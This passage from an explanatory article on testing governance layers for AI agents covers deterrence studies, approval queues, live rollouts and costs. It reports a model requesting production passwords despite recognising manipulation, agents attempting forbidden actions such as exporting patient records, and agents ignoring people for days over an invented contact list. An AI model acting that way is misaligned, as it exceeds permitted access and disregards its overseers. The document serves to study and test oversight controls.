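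An agent might attempt fewer forbidden actions once a layer starts blocking them, or more if it relies on the layer to catch them. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested for a deterrent effect by asking six models to use simulated tools for forbidden actions, such as exporting patient records. Each model worked without a layer, with one that only logged violations, and with one that blocked them. With neutral instructions, blocking changed the share of runs with a forbidden attempt by at most 4.5 percentage points for any model. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the test could not reliably detect effects smaller than about 10 to 13 points. Blocking did reduce leaks of personal data, by 6 to 31 points depending on the model.

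One run suggests what reliance on a layer could look like. Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the request as attempted manipulation in its reasoning, but then wrote that the tools had their own access controls, which could decide whether the user had permission. It requested four production passwords and keys, and the layer blocked the requests, which would otherwise have succeeded. A single run doesn't show that the layer caused this reasoning, particularly since the model got no information about the blocking until the layer refused a call.

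These runs were also too short to show gradual adaptation, averaging one to three model calls. To test for it, the shop could run two copies of an agent on the direct path from the same snapshots, one with a month of governed work in its memory and one with an empty memory. If the experienced copy repeats refund requests more often, it has probably come to depend on the layer.

### Queues and shared systems

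A test that runs one refund at a time can't show what happens when hundreds arrive together. Suppose a supervisor takes two minutes on average to approve a refund, and so can handle 30 an hour. If requests arrive at random and review times vary as simple queueing models assume, the average time from request to approval is 1/(30 − a) hours, where a is the number of requests per hour.

| Requests per hour | Average time to approval |
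|---|---|
| 15 | 4 minutes |
| 27 | 20 minutes |
| 29 | 60 minutes |

A paired test would add two minutes to every governed run, whatever the load. At 29 requests an hour in deployment, many agents would time out, and some customers would write to complain or apply again.

The supervisor's judgement may suffer too. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that reviewers faced with too many requests become tired, trust the system too readily and eventually approve by reflex. They recommend capping each reviewer's load and tracking the age of waiting requests, the time spent on each review and how often reviewers overrule the agent. They also suggest planting requests known to be bad and comparing the number that reviewers catch at normal working speed with the number they catch when they have enough time.

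In CASEL's simulator, human approval always leaves 4% of errors, no matter how many actions people have to review. CASEL's layer sends 8.7% of actions to a person, and each task has 20 actions. A shop running 1,000 such tasks a day would need 1,740 approvals, which would take 58 hours of work a day at two minutes each.

Runs can also affect one another through the systems they share. A layer that reads the account back after every refund adds calls to the payment service, and those calls may exceed a rate limit once all agents use the layer. Reid and colleagues describe a less obvious case from mid-2025, when four agents were organising an event. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts, and another created an empty file with a matching name. Every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list existed. They searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there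 was no list.

Testing any of these agents alone would have missed this. Reid and colleagues recommend starting with a few agents in an isolated environment, adding more as trust in the controls grows, and injecting faults where agents hand work to one another. In live use, the shop can raise the governed share of its traffic from 10% to 50% and watch the refunds that still go directly. If those refunds get slower or fail more often, the arms are not independent.

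### Testing in live use

Several designs test the layer on real work. They differ in what they keep the same and in what they put at risk.

| Design | What stays the same | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Paired test | Starting state, random draws and faults | The bench may differ from live use |
| Observation mode | The agent's normal behaviour on real tasks | Shows verdicts but not the effects of refusals |
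| Randomised rollout | The period and, on average, the customers | Customers suffer real errors, and the arms can interfere |
| Alternating the layer on and off | Staff, customers and shared systems, on average | Effects carry over from one period to the next |
| Live fault experiment | The period and, on average, the users | Deliberately causes faults for real users |

In observation mode, the layer records what it would have blocked but lets everything through. Cartagena and Teixeira found that this changed the share of runs without a forbidden attempt by at most 2.7 points, which is compatible with no change. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* points out that when an outside company runs the agent and provides only logs, the only option is to check those logs afterwards. A stricter version of observation mode carries out no actions. In an example from *Testing Agentic Service Systems*,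 real travellers submit real requests and judge the agent's plans, but the agent buys nothing.

Observation mode can also show that a larger test is unnecessary. If the layer adds no text or delay, it can't affect a task until it first intervenes. So a layer that would have intervened in 2 of 10,000 tasks can change the outcome of at most 0.02% of tasks like those.

A randomised rollout measures the real average effect, including the effect of faults nobody anticipated, but it needs many customers when errors are rare. Detecting a drop in double payments from 1% to 0.5% with 80% probability takes about 4,700 customers in each arm. During the test, about 47 customers on the direct path and 23 on the governed path would be paid twice.

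Companies in other fields already use live experiments to check offline results. *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026), which describes agents that write and tune machine-learning models at LinkedIn, warns that a model with equal or better offline scores can behave differently with live traffic and user feedback. In advertising, by contrast, the results were more encouraging. *Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two offline methods with four decisions that live experiments had confirmed, and both methods got the direction right all four times. This is modest evidence, because guessing would get all four right about 6% of the time, and it doesn't show that the methods also got the size right.

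Alternating the layer on and off for everyone, known as a switchback experiment, suits cases in which customers share a queue. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Marketplace Feedback for Objective-Weight Adaptation* (2026) reports a switchback experiment at DoorDash, a delivery company, that compared a learned method of adjusting how deliveries are assigned against the company's existing system. The new method grouped more orders together and saved couriers' time without making service worse for customers. Splitting couriers or orders at random would have been harder to interpret, because both groups would have competed for the same deliveries.

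The shop could randomly decide every four hours whether the governance layer is on. A backlog of approvals from one period would carry over into the next, so the analysis should leave out the start of each period. Two weeks give 84 periods, which are the independent units regardless of how many refunds each contains.

Netflix injects faults into its live service. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment on the service that remembers where a viewer stopped watching. The platform picks 1% of users at random and makes their calls to this service fail, then checks whether they can still play videos. Another 1% form the control group. Each group gets its own small copy of the servers, so that moving users to different machines affects both groups equally.

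Several rules limit the damage. Experiments run only on weekdays between 9 am and 5 pm, when engineers are at work, and together they may affect at most 5% of the traffic in any region. The platform also stops an experiment early if too many users have trouble. This check uses a separate data feed because the platform's usual measurements arrive about five minutes late.

Netflix compares a group that gets a fault with a group that doesn't. Testing whether a layer protects against faults would need four groups, one for each combination of path and fault. Netflix's design is also much safer for video than for payments, because a viewer who loses their place in a film can find it again, while a customer who has received 160 dollars might not send 80 back.

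### When to run a paired test first

A paired test should come first if the harm is rare, expensive or hard to undo, and the tester can restore the systems involved. Lost replies in a refund process meet both conditions. A few hundred pairs can show whether the layer prevents double payments at all, and which legitimate refunds it blocks, before any customer is at risk. Such a test is also the best way to compare versions of a layer or find which component matters. If the result is good, the shop can reweight it with its own fault rates, record the effect it expects, and check that prediction in a small randomised rollout.

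A paired test is the wrong tool if the effect depends mainly on approval queues, competition between customers or habits that take months to form. It also can't show how often a fault occurs; logs are needed for that. If the outside systems can't be restored or realistically simulated, a careful rollout will usually be more informative than pairs that start from different states.

### What it costs

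Each scenario needs at least two runs, one per execution path, or four if each path is run with and without a fault. With four runs per scenario, 400 scenarios repeated four times take 6,400 runs. Cartagena and Teixeira paid about 120 dollars for 17,496 planned runs, or less than a cent each. At that price, 6,400 runs would cost about 44 dollars, but their runs were short and used simulated tools. At one dollar per run, which a long coding task could easily exceed, the test would cost 6,400 dollars.

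Running fewer scenarios saves money but adds error. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) studied agents in live use and found that estimating their pass rates from 100 scenarios, about 19% of the full set, gave an average error of about 3 points. Some of this error would cancel in a paired test, since both arms run the same scenarios. However, a subset chosen to predict the pass rate may leave out the few scenarios in which the layer does anything.

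Restoring the environment often takes more work than running the agent. A team has to build simulated services, save every relevant part of the state and check that restored runs match. Netflix's platform took one to four engineers about three years, though it was built for live experiments across a very large system. A team can start with much less work by using tasks that begin from a fresh database and involve only one outside service.

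The shop can't stop a provider from changing or withdrawing a hosted model, so it should record the date and model version of each pair and budget for repeating a core set of pairs from time to time. It could instead run an open model on its own server and keep it unchanged for years, but if its real agent uses a hosted model, the result would be about a different agent.
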